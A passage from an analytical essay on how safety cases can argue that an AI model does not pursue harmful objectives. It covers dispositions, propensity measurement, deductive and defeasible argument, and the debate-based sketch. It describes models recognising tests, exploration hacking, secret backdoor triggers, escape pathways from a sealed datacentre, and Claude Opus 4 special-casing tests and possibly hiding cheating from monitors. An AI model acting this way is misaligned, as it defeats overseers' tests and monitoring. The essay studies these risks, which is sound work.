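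Because B has to be intrinsic, the analysis also identifies whose disposition provides protection. Lewis describes Willie, a weak and peaceful man with a very big brother who is neither weak nor peaceful. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible is his brother's. Likewise, if a monitor blocks every harmful action that M attempts, the monitor is the reason M completes none. The author should put the monitor in its own sub-goal and not count its successes as evidence about M.

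On Lewis's analysis, the author can show that M is disposed not to do harm by finding one suitable property, perhaps a trained habit of declining to use other people's credentials. It is much harder to show that M is not disposed to do harm, because the author must show that no property in M would combine with any relevant stimulus to cause harm.

M could even have both dispositions under the same conditions. Lewis accepts that the same glass could be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck, provided one disposition is finkish. M might have a learned tendency to exploit any password it sees and a learned check that shuts that tendency down when it sees a password. M behaves well as long as the check works. But an author who found only the check would miss the tendency, and later training could weaken the check while leaving the tendency intact.

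### Counting the cases

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman argue that conditional analyses face five more problems even after they have been revised to handle finks and masks. They call one of these problems Achilles' heels. A sturdy concrete block might have one weak spot where a light tap at exactly the right angle would shatter it. If the block is positioned so that the next tap will land there, "it would break if struck" is true, even though the block is sturdy overall. Another problem is that dispositions come in degrees, and a plain if-then statement doesn't. Some dispositions also have no particular stimulus. A talkative person, for example, doesn't need a special occasion to talk.

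Their proposal ties a disposition to many precise if-then statements and requires a suitable proportion of them to be true. The sorcerer's glass is fragile because it would break in most possible situations in which something strikes it, since few of them include a sorcerer. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that these statements have to be as specific as possible, so "If M finds a password" would be much too vague. Nobody could write out the full list, because each statement would have to describe an entire situation, including the task, the rest of the file and everything M had read so far.

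Anyone using this account in a safety argument would have to say which situations count, how much weight each gets and what proportion is enough. The natural choice is to weight each situation by how often it occurs in use, which brings the claim close to the rate reading. But then M's disposition could change without any change in M. Suppose M commits violations only when it reads bank details, which might happen in one in a million of its actions in research and one in ten in payroll. Moving M from research to payroll would then make the weighted proportion of bad cases 100,000 times larger. Anyone who thinks that dispositions are intrinsic has to choose the weights another way, and there is no agreed way to do it.

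The account also has an uncomfortable consequence for models with an Achilles' heel. Suppose M sends out confidential files only when its input contains one strange string of 40 characters. M keeps the files safe in nearly every possible situation, so on this account it is disposed to keep them safe. That conclusion is reasonable for the concrete block, because falling objects hit its weak spot only by chance. But an attacker will search for M's weak spot deliberately, and may need to find it only once.

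Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds And Dispositions*, defend another alternative, on which a thing has a disposition because it belongs to a kind whose members generally respond that way. For example, a drop of liquid is flammable because liquids of its kind burn when lit. M's kind might be "models trained by this method", and tests of other models trained that way would then be relevant to M. But two models from the same company are much less alike than two drops of the same liquid, and even a little further training can change how a model behaves.

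### Why propensity can't be defined by what M would do if it tried

Conditional analysis has had more success with capability. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". There must be background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, under which the model's outputs reliably succeed across the relevant tasks if they are best explained as directed at those tasks. The quotation marks are there because Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models are agents.

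They offer a behavioral test for trying. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had told the model to answer 57 to everything, the answer would be correct but wouldn't change with the numbers, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model can add. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and scores the rest.

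Measuring propensity requires the discarded outputs. Say M gets 1,000 requests for malware, refuses 980 of them, and writes working malware in 19 of the other 20 cases. The evaluator would ignore the refusals and find that M succeeds 95% of the time when it tries. This calculation leaves out M's propensity to try, which is 2% on these requests. Any definition that begins "if M tried" assumes that M tries, but a claim about propensity is supposed to tell us how likely M is to try.

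Finding one set of conditions in which a model reliably writes malware is enough to show that it can. But a claim about what the model tends to do has to cover the conditions it will ordinarily meet, so one contrived prompt doesn't settle it.

Defining propensity as what M would try to do if s occurred has the same counterexamples as the simple conditional analysis, because it is that analysis with an attempt as the response.

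Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a hard case for their own analysis. They think that training on human feedback mostly leaves a model's abilities alone and reduces how often it tries to do harmful things. If this training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. They suggest a possible amendment, which requires that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. They measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. With this amendment, what a model can do depends partly on what it tends to do.

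### Measuring a propensity as a curve

Voudouris and colleagues hold that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions but depend on different features of a situation. Capability varies with how demanding the task is, while propensity varies with incentives, including whether the user offers a moral justification and whether there are signs of oversight. The researchers write the quantity to be measured as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behavior v given the situation's features π and the model's hidden properties θ.

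Before measuring a disposition, the evaluator has to decide whether to measure the bare model or the model with its prompts, filters and tools. The measurement then takes three steps. The evaluator proposes which features of the situation causally affect the behavior, defines and measures those features independently of how the model behaves, and then varies them systematically and records how the probability of the behavior changes.

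A single score leaves out information that the third step would provide. Suppose the evaluator varies whether a stolen password is the only way to finish the task and whether the prompt mentions monitoring, with equal numbers of tests for each of the four combinations. Two very different models could both have an overall violation rate of 1%. One could have a rate of 1% in every combination, while the other could have a rate of 4% when the password is the only way and the prompt doesn't mention monitoring, and zero otherwise. Voudouris and colleagues make a similar complaint about benchmarks. They imagine someone who tests a cup of tea with eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt, and reports a temperature of 62.5% because five of them reacted.

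They hope that a curve fitted to harmless situations will extend to dangerous ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. This requires placing harmless and dangerous situations on a common scale, which they call the primary scientific challenge. They concede that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter. Their examples are deliberately simple illustrations, and they report no measurements. The curve would not reflect a trigger that the evaluator never thought to include in π.

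Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, did take measurements. Their starting point is that too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. They ask which of three offers is best: $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model may choose the third and a timid one the first. So each question has a window of propensity values, from L to U, within which the model will probably choose well. If θ is the model's propensity, the probability of success is

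P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) ÷ σ(a′r)²

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), r is half the width of the window, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The first factor falls when θ drops below L, and the second falls when θ rises above U. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the window, and a controls how steep the sides are.

For the question about the three offers, they set L to −3 and U to 1, on a scale from risk-seeking (negative) to risk-averse (positive). If a = 1, then r = 2 and a′ is about 1.65, which gives the following probabilities.

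| Propensity θ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the best offer | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The researchers estimate a model's propensity by finding the value of θ that makes its answers to about 250 such questions most probable. In this example, a right answer is about five times as probable if θ is 0 as if it is 2, and a wrong answer is about eight times as probable if θ is 2 as if it is 0.

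Twelve models were tested on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer beyond their knowledge. System prompts instructed them to show each tendency at seven different strengths. In most cases the requested and measured strengths had a correlation of 0.9 or more, although GPT-4o's was only 0.60 on introversion and one model's was only 0.12. A measured θ therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and a safety argument that attributes it to the weights has to include results under other prompts.

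Knowing a model's propensities also helped slightly to predict which new questions it would get right. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensity information to a predictor that already used 18 kinds of task difficulty raised its accuracy score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) by 0.019 for benchmarks it had not seen and hardly at all for those it had.

None of the four tendencies closely resembles pursuing harmful objectives, and the researchers leave long tasks by autonomous agents for later work. The two-sided formula may also be more than a safety claim needs. A model cannot have too little harmful ambition, so the lower limit, L, drops out and only the upper limit remains. The two-sided formula would suit caution better, since a model can refuse too much or too little.

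*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism, with more than 8,000 questions. The researchers haven't yet used it to estimate any system's propensity. As a check, they compared the window one AI model intended for each question with the window another model assigned without seeing the first. The two windows matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. A one-level difference is large on a seven-level scale. In the example above, moving θ from 1 to 2, or the whole window down by one, cuts the probability of success from 0.54 to 0.17.

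### What a list of sub-goals can still support

If-then sub-goals don't define M's disposition. "If M finds a password, it doesn't use it" could be true of a model that is disposed to use passwords, if a system prompt stops it from using them. It could also be false of a model that is disposed not to use them, if planted text overcomes the disposition.

A finite list doesn't guarantee the disposition either. If each sub-goal describes a single situation, the list leaves out nearly every other situation. The author can write broader sub-goals, such as "M does not use any password that it finds in any file", but each of these is a claim about a narrower disposition and has the same problems. Adding "unless something interferes" doesn't help much. Lewis reports Martin's objection that such a proviso, once spelled out, means that the thing's dispositions stay the same, which makes the definition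 circular. Lewis avoids the circularity by appealing to an intrinsic property, but then the author has to show that M has that property.

Lewis thinks the simple analysis is still true "as a rough and ready generalization", because fragile things usually break when struck. Similarly, if M were disposed to do harm and the tests gave it suitable opportunities, it would probably have done some. Tests that find no harm are therefore evidence against a harmful disposition, but that evidence is weaker the more likely it is that something hid the disposition.

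Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that M is disposed to do harm. A harmless M would certainly pass the tests, and a harmful M would have a 5% chance of passing if nothing hid its disposition. A pass then lowers that estimate to about 0.6%. But if there is a 50% chance that a harmful M would recognize the tests and behave perfectly, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 5.5%.

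The author can add sub-goals to address these doubts. These could state that the tests used a frozen copy of the version now in service, that M also behaved well without its system prompt and filters, and that M's conduct stayed the same when testers varied the signs of monitoring. The last is the hardest to support, because testers control which signs M sees but not what it infers from them.

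## The view that sub-goals can be made jointly sufficient

A list of if-then sub-goals leaves gaps, and one response is to write each gap down as a further premise until the premises together guarantee the goal. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes this a general rule for safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They tolerate inductive steps early in a system's development, when the argument is incomplete anyway, but expect the safety case's author to replace them later.

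### Why each step should guarantee its conclusion

The case for this rule starts from the limits of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, take the example of airliners, whose critical systems may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. If all an engineer knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Establishing the required rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Engineers can certify aircraft because they begin with good reasons to think that the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n hours without one are likely.

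By the same reasoning, if the company knew only that M had taken 10 million actions in a year without a violation, the chance of a second such year would be about 50%. Any greater confidence has to come from an argument about why M behaves well.

Bloomfield and Rushby object to inductive steps, in which the sub-goals only "strongly suggest" the goal, because such a step hides either a fallacy or a missing sub-goal, which may be false. For instance, the step from "M passed 10,000 tests" to "M does not pursue harmful objectives" relies on the assumption that M's good behavior wasn't just a result of recognizing the tests. If the author states this assumption as a separate sub-goal, a reviewer can ask for evidence and challenge it without having to think of it first.

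Assurance 2.0 calls the extra premise a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with three claims about a software test: the method of judging the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software in use. The side-claim is that nothing else could have spoiled the process, since without it the three claims don't establish that the whole process is sound. Logically, a side-claim is one more sub-goal. Whoever writes the safety case draws it separately because it justifies the step, and can support it with its own argument or leave it as an explicit assumption.

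When an author divides a goal over a list, the side-claim must establish that the list is complete and that the goal distributes over it, meaning that the goal is true of the whole whenever it is true of each item. For example, "the crate weighs under 50 kilos" doesn't distribute over a complete list of the crate's contents, because items that each weigh under 50 kilos can together weigh more.

When nobody can yet identify the missing premise, the author can add a placeholder, "something missing here". The placeholder has no supporting evidence, but it makes the step formally deductive and stays in the diagram as a reminder of the gap.

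### Where the uncertainty goes

A deductive structure moves all the uncertainty out of the steps between goals and into the evidence and side-claims. The premises only have to be "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is at most reasonable or plausible too.

An author therefore needs a way to decide when evidence is good enough to treat a claim as true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. One measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

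[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In the earlier example, a harmless M was certain to pass the tests and a harmful M had a 5% chance of passing, which gives a weight of 0.90. With a 50% chance that a harmful M would recognize the tests and behave perfectly, its chance of passing rises to 52.5% and the weight falls to 0.31. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually advise putting numbers on these probabilities, and think that rough judgments of low, medium and high are already useful.

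The finished argument should be indefeasible, which means that its authors and reviewers have considered the credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. Other doubts can remain if someone has identified, examined and accepted them. For example, the company could accept that its scorers mislabel one test in a thousand, but it could not claim an indefeasible argument if nobody had investigated whether M recognizes tests.

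*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a way to calculate probabilistic confidence in a goal from confidence in its sub-goals, but treats this as secondary to indefeasibility and the search for objections.

All this is demanding for the author of a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them. They mainly have conventional systems in mind, such as flight controls and nuclear plants, and leave AI to other papers. An engineer can check a list of a flight controller's components against the design, because its designers chose the architecture. There is no such list for M's dispositions, because nobody designed them part by part.

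### What one unresolved doubt does to the rest

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The argument is about capability, but it shows how the method treats doubt.

One of its goals is that the company would notice a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three sub-goals allow one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. These add up to seven days, but they don't guarantee the goal because time could pass between the stages. Adding a side-claim that each stage follows the last without delay makes the sub-goals sufficient.

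Barrett and colleagues then consider the defeater that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Until someone refutes or confirms it, the claim it challenges and every claim above that one, up to the top of the safety case, count as unsupported. If the defeater is confirmed, the company has to change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining risk if it is minor. This rule is stricter than the GSN standard's example, in which a goal keeps some support after one of its three sub-goals fails.

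Under this rule, an uninvestigated suggestion that M recognized it was being tested would leave "M does not pursue harmful objectives" unsupported, along with the top goal if the argument needs that sub-goal. The rule prevents a company from using favorable but irrelevant results to obscure a serious doubt. However, a doubt that nobody knows how to resolve could block a safety case indefinitely.

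One of the doubts in the cyber argument concerns a disposition, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of eight doubts was to be correct. The panel put the scheming doubt at 19% and the other seven at between 62% and 73%. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can agree and still be wrong. Even a 19% doubt leaves the top goal unsupported until somebody settles it.

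The researchers also calculated that an author needs about 99.3% confidence in every part of the seven-day argument to have 95% confidence in its goal. The goal depends on all seven parts: three claims that rest on evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. Barrett and colleagues expect this level of confidence to be extremely difficult to reach, and the seven-day argument is only a fragment of a full safety case. They also point out that a more thorough argument can, perversely, score worse because each extra claim adds some doubt.

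### Four ways to split the goal

Checking whether the sub-goals guarantee a goal is easier when the claims have a standard form. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) rewrite each claim as "Object O satisfies property P in environment E" and translate the argument into a logic program. One example is a safety case meant to persuade a father that a student, Tim, is a safe driver to take his son to a football game. The sub-goals cover Tim's driving but not the condition of his car.

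The author of M's safety case can make the same kind of omission in several ways, depending on how they split the goal.

| Split by | Example of a sub-goal | Extra premise | What guarantees the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful objective | M does not pursue the theft of customer data | The list contains every harmful objective | All the sub-goals and the extra premise |
| Type of situation | M does not pursue harmful objectives when it can't finish its task | The list covers every situation, and no harmful objective shows up only across several of them | All the sub-goals and the extra premise |
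| Pathway to harm | M does not pursue harmful objectives by planting flaws in code | The list contains every pathway | All the sub-goals and the extra premise |
| Necessary condition | M can't work out which actions would advance a harmful objective | Nothing can pursue an objective without being able to do this | Any one sub-goal and its extra premise |

**Harmful objectives.** The list might include stealing data, sabotaging research and getting into other companies' systems. M could avoid all of these and still pursue something nobody listed, such as steering contracts to a particular supplier. The author can make the list complete by adding "any other harmful objective". But the sub-goal that M pursues no other harmful objective is nearly as hard to support as the original goal.

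A complete list of situation types is easy to write. M either can or can't finish its task honestly, and it either does or doesn't see signs of monitoring, so four types cover every situation. The sub-goal for each type still covers countless situations that nobody has observed.

The goal may also fail to distribute if testers score one situation at a time. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes an AI research assistant whose answers are each reasonable on their own but systematically keep researchers away from one promising direction. A tester who looked at each answer separately would miss this pattern. The safety argument therefore needs a premise about harm that builds up over many sessions, as well as one about the completeness of the list.

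Anthropic has worked from a list of nine pathways to harm. The claim that such a list is complete can have real support, because the pathways depend partly on the system's surroundings, which engineers design. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent can affect the world only by escaping, sending out a research paper, or sending out malicious code. Buhl and colleagues add a side-claim that there are no pathways beyond these three, to be supported by threat modelling and expert advice.

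M edits files, runs commands and sends messages, so a list of its pathways would be longer and harder to complete. The author also has to be careful about what each sub-goal asserts, because blocking a pathway shows that M can't do harm that way, but M might still try.

**Necessary conditions.** Let H mean that M pursues a harmful objective, and suppose that H requires both A and B. Then showing that A is false is enough to show that H is false, whether or not B is true. The author doesn't need a complete list of necessary conditions, or of anything else. If M is a spam filter, for example, it can't work out which actions would advance an objective, so the author could rule out H without listing any objectives, situations or pathways.

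The extra premise, that the condition is necessary, can be false. For example, M could pursue a harmful objective openly if nobody read the logs in time, so showing that M is bad at hiding what it does wouldn't show that it can't pursue one.

This split also handles uncertainty better. Suppose the author has three sub-goals, is 90% confident in each and has no doubts about the extra premises. If the goal needs all three, confidence in it is about 73% when the doubts are independent, and between 70% and 90% however they are related. If any one is enough, confidence is 99.9% when they are independent and at least 90% in any case. (The limits that hold regardless of how the doubts are related are called Fréchet bounds, and Bloomfield and Rushby use them in their method.)

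The split gives little help with a capable model. M writes software and plans research, so nobody could credibly claim that it is unable to work out which actions would advance a harmful objective. The author must therefore argue that M has no such objective, which is the mechanism reading of the goal and the same claim the split was meant to break down.

### The debate-based sketch

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a detailed attempt to support an alignment claim through sub-goals. Pfau, one of its authors, describes the approach as a middle way between running tests, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a model obeys a specification on every input, which seems too hard. The researchers would prove that a certain kind of training rewards honesty, then gather evidence that the training worked.

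The agent in the sketch does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The debates in training are about whether the agent's answers are right. The judge's verdict determines the reward, and a model may stand in for the human judge.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This is unusual, since someone can be honest but mistaken, or dishonest and still tell the truth for the wrong reasons. The definition lets them replace a claim about the model's motives with a claim about its error rate, which is the rate reading of the goal. Each of their four claims then has its own structure.

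**Training has reached an approximate equilibrium.** Neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. The author has to show that such a pair of debaters exists within realistic limits on computing power, that training has converged, and that it has converged to a genuine equilibrium. The last part is the hardest because a model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about.

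Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main way training could miss the equilibrium, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box blank. To rule it out, they need exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial rewards by leaving strategies untried. In 2025 they didn't know how to get robust guarantees and called this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back.

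**A model at equilibrium makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.** Nobody can check the answers directly, because the scheme is for questions too hard for human judges. The sketch compares them with the result of an imaginary exhaustive debate, which would follow every argument and counterargument to the end and have each one judged. The author has to show that real debates give nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one, and that those answers are mostly true.

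The second of these requires that debate is a good way to find the truth, that the judges have no large systematic bias, and that small changes in the probabilities fed into the debate don't change its result (stability). The sketch leaves the evidence box for stability blank too. Even this argument needs a completeness claim, which appears as a side-claim that nothing else could go wrong, with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws) as its evidence.

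**The error rate does not drift past ε in use.** ε is somewhat larger than ε′. The developer keeps judging the model's actions by debate and retraining it while it is in use, so the model faces the same incentives as before.

Buhl and colleagues consider a setting that tolerates an error rate of ε, and they treat each remaining mistake as though a competent adversary had chosen it. They then argue that sabotaging a research project would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't commit that many in one run.

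Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 5,000 actions, ε is one in 1,000 and Z is 20. The agent makes five mistakes in an average run, and if mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about one in three million. But if one run in 50 contained 250 mistakes and the others contained none, the average would be the same and sabotage would be common. The limit ε therefore has to hold within each run, which is why the frequent retraining matters. The runs also must not build on one another. Resetting the datacentre helps, although the researchers note that the agent might interfere with the reset and that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

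This is the low-stakes condition in practice. In a high-stakes setting, retraining would come too late, so the developer would need to rule out the possibility that the model behaves well throughout training and then does harm even once.

The sketch is also less strictly deductive than it looks. It labels some steps deductive even though the sub-claims don't strictly imply the claim, because they could be rephrased to do so. For brevity, it also treats each claim as either true or false, but it says that a real safety case should state probabilities.

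### What later work has filled in

The sketch relied on a debate method that its inventors had not yet published. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have since published it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025, revised July 2026).

The method addresses a weakness in earlier forms of debate. A dishonest debater could break an easy question into sub-questions so hard that neither side could find the flaw, even if both knew there was one. The honest debater would then fail to win. In the new method, one debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

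When an AI system submits a large change to a program, the older rules require a reviewer who suspects a bug to find it. The new rules instead let the reviewer assign low probabilities to the claims that look doubtful, and the system then has to supply enough tests to make the change as a whole convincing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, under certain assumptions about the questions. An honest prover can always win if it can break the question down stably into claims that can be settled. An honest estimator that uses about as much computation as a dishonest prover can win against it on average, even when the breakdown is unstable.

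The stability requirement excludes, for example, an argument whose conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a probability of 98%, this drops to about 13%. A judge probably can't tell 98% from 99.9%, so the method rejects such arguments, including correct ones. The sketch's blank box for stability is therefore less worrying for safety, because if few real research questions have stable arguments, the system would be safe but not very useful.

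An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each claim taken separately. The discovery supports the case for deductive steps, since a claimed proof gives critics something exact to check. But the error also shows that experts can mistake an invalid step for a deductive one.

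The results provide much of what the sketch needed to show that its debates reward correct answers. They describe what good players can achieve, so they can't show that training has turned a particular model into a good player. That still depends on exploration guarantees. The results also don't show that the human judges are accurate, which Buhl and colleagues expected to be one of the hardest parts.

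### Whether the guarantee only moves the problem

A critic can object that making sub-goals jointly sufficient is too easy. Any set of sub-goals guarantees any goal once the author adds the premise "if these sub-goals are true, the goal is true". The placeholder "something missing here" has the same effect. Adding the side-claim "M behaves in every other situation as it did in the tests" makes the argument valid, but the side-claim then asserts the whole disposition without proof.

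The other way to get a guarantee is to change the goal. Buhl and colleagues set a goal about how often the model gives wrong answers, so their argument proves nothing about what the model wants. They list as an open problem how far honest answers carry over to aligned actions. Their argument still depends on a claim about the model's dispositions, because it fails without the exploration guarantee. This guarantee is a counterfactual claim that the model would not have earned much more reward with strategies it never tried.

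Defenders can reply that the argument always needed this premise, and that an inductive version would depend on it just as heavily but leave it unstated. Once the premise has its own box, reviewers can see that the whole argument depends on it, and researchers know what to work on. Buhl and colleagues used their sketch this way, to identify research problems.

The reply is convincing up to a point, but making a premise explicit doesn't support it. The author gains more than clarity only if the new premise is easier to test than the old goal. "M behaves in every other situation as it did in the tests" is no easier to test, since it needs the same evidence that the goal lacked. The exploration guarantee may be easier, because it concerns rewards in a game with definite rules, and researchers can at least retrain an opponent and see what happens. The claim that the sealed datacentre has only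 three pathways to harm is easier still to test, because engineers can inspect the building's connections.

The approach therefore works best when the list describes something people designed, such as a training game or a datacentre, and worst when it covers a model's possible objectives or the situations the model might meet. Even in the favorable case, the guarantee is conditional. Under the rule that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0, the gaps in the debate-based sketch would leave its top claim unsupported, which fits its authors' view that nobody could yet make the argument strong. The rule works only if reviewers enforce it. GSN lets an author mark a completeness claim as an assumption without supporting it, and a busy reviewer may mistake the valid argument above it for a finished one.

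## The view that only converging, defeasible evidence is available

On this view, "M does not pursue harmful objectives" can have the same kind of support as many scientific claims about unobserved cases, but no stronger kind. Scientists rarely deduce such claims from a complete set of premises. For example, the claim that a new drug does not damage the liver covers patients who have yet to take it. Researchers support it with animal studies, clinical trials, an account of how the body breaks the drug down, and doctors' reports once the drug is on sale. This evidence does not guarantee the claim, and a cluster of liver failures could overturn it.

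The best argument for the view is that the deductive approach also relies on defeasible evidence, because only inductive evidence can support a premise such as "M behaves in every other situation as it did in the tests".

### How a hypothesis about unseen behavior gains support

A hypothesis gains support by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, and by explaining varied evidence better than its rivals do. The most important rival to "M is harmless" is "M is harmful and hides it", so the author needs evidence that one explains better than the other.

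Anthropic (2025) tried this with Claude Opus 4. During training, the model sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing code that worked only for the tests it had to pass. Anthropic took measures against this, and its monitors then flagged less cheating. The model might have been cheating less or hiding it better. Anthropic reasoned that if the model was hiding it, it would mention cheating less in its written reasoning but continue to cheat in its code. Anthropic therefore compared how often a monitor flagged cheating when shown only the reasoning and comments and when shown everything. The two rates moved together, which Anthropic took as evidence that the model really was cheating less.

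METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It thought nobody knew how the two rates should differ in a model that was learning to hide its cheating. If so, the comparison gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, which influenced GSN, was designed for defeasible conclusions. Toulmin attaches a qualifier such as "presumably" to the conclusion and states what would defeat it. In his example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless, say, both his parents were foreigners. One can reasonably draw this conclusion before checking on the parents. Similarly, M committed no violations in testing, so presumably it does not pursue harmful objectives, unless it recognized the tests.

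### Counting the doubts that remain

Toulmin's layout does not specify how confident a reader should be in a claim qualified by "presumably". In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed basing confidence on the doubts that the argument's author has ruled out, a method now called eliminative argumentation. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and says that it increases as the author eliminates doubts.

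Suppose the company claims that M does not use passwords it finds, and cites tests that recorded no violations. Last month's logs might show M using one, which would rebut the claim. The scoring software might have missed some violations, which Goodenough would call an undermining defeater because it casts doubt on the evidence. M might also have recognized that it was being tested, which would undercut the inference from the tests to the claim. If engineers search the logs and rescore the tests by hand without finding a problem, they have eliminated the first two doubts but not the third.

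The method records this as 2|3, read "two out of three". The count is called a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, but it is not a probability in the usual sense, so 2|3 does not mean that the claim is 67% likely. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) point out in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that the method does not define how much confidence should rise with each doubt eliminated.

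The count has other weaknesses that make it less useful than the list of doubts itself. It treats a remote doubt and a serious one alike, so an author could raise ten trivial doubts, dispose of them all and move from 2|3 to 12|13 without learning anything important. An author could also change the count by splitting one doubt into two. A team that finds a new problem goes from 9|9 to 9|10, which looks worse although the team now knows more.

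Safety engineers also disagree about what resolving a doubt achieves. Diemert and colleagues describe two perspectives. On the deductive one, resolving a doubt only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the defeasible one, finding and resolving the doubt entitles the author to some extra confidence.

Each is right for a different starting point. In the earlier example, passing the tests lowered the chance that M is harmful from 10% to about 0.6%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the tests ran on an old version that would have passed anyway. A pass then lowers the chance that M is harmful only to about 3.6%. Confirming that the tests ran on the right version lowers it to about 0.6%, so resolving the doubt helps. But a reviewer who had never considered the version would have started with an estimate of about 0.6%, raised it to about 3.6% on hearing the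 doubt, and returned to about 0.6% once the doubt was resolved.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes adding eliminative argumentation to GSN, which changes how engineers work. The company asks them to record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, helps to expose flaws. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, whose most commonly reported ways of assessing confidence included raising defeaters, peer review and checklists. The practitioners preferred such methods to numerical ones.

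### Nine pathways and a few dozen claims

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 is a full-length example of converging evidence about a real model. It covers sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalls that the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, mostly to find out who would notice if the model did something strange and what they would do.

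The report is organized around three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions, although it may still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

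The claim about goals is closest to "M does not pursue harmful objectives". Anthropic supported it with well over a dozen kinds of behavioral test, hundreds of hours of conversation with the model, monitoring of use inside the company, and experience with earlier models. It also cited two exercises in which auditors found misbehavior that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic does not consider any single monitoring measure strong evidence, and relies on the combination.

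Bowman describes the result as a few dozen small claims. Anthropic used them to argue separately about nine representative pathways to catastrophe, and rated how reassuring each consideration was.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from the model's propensities | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
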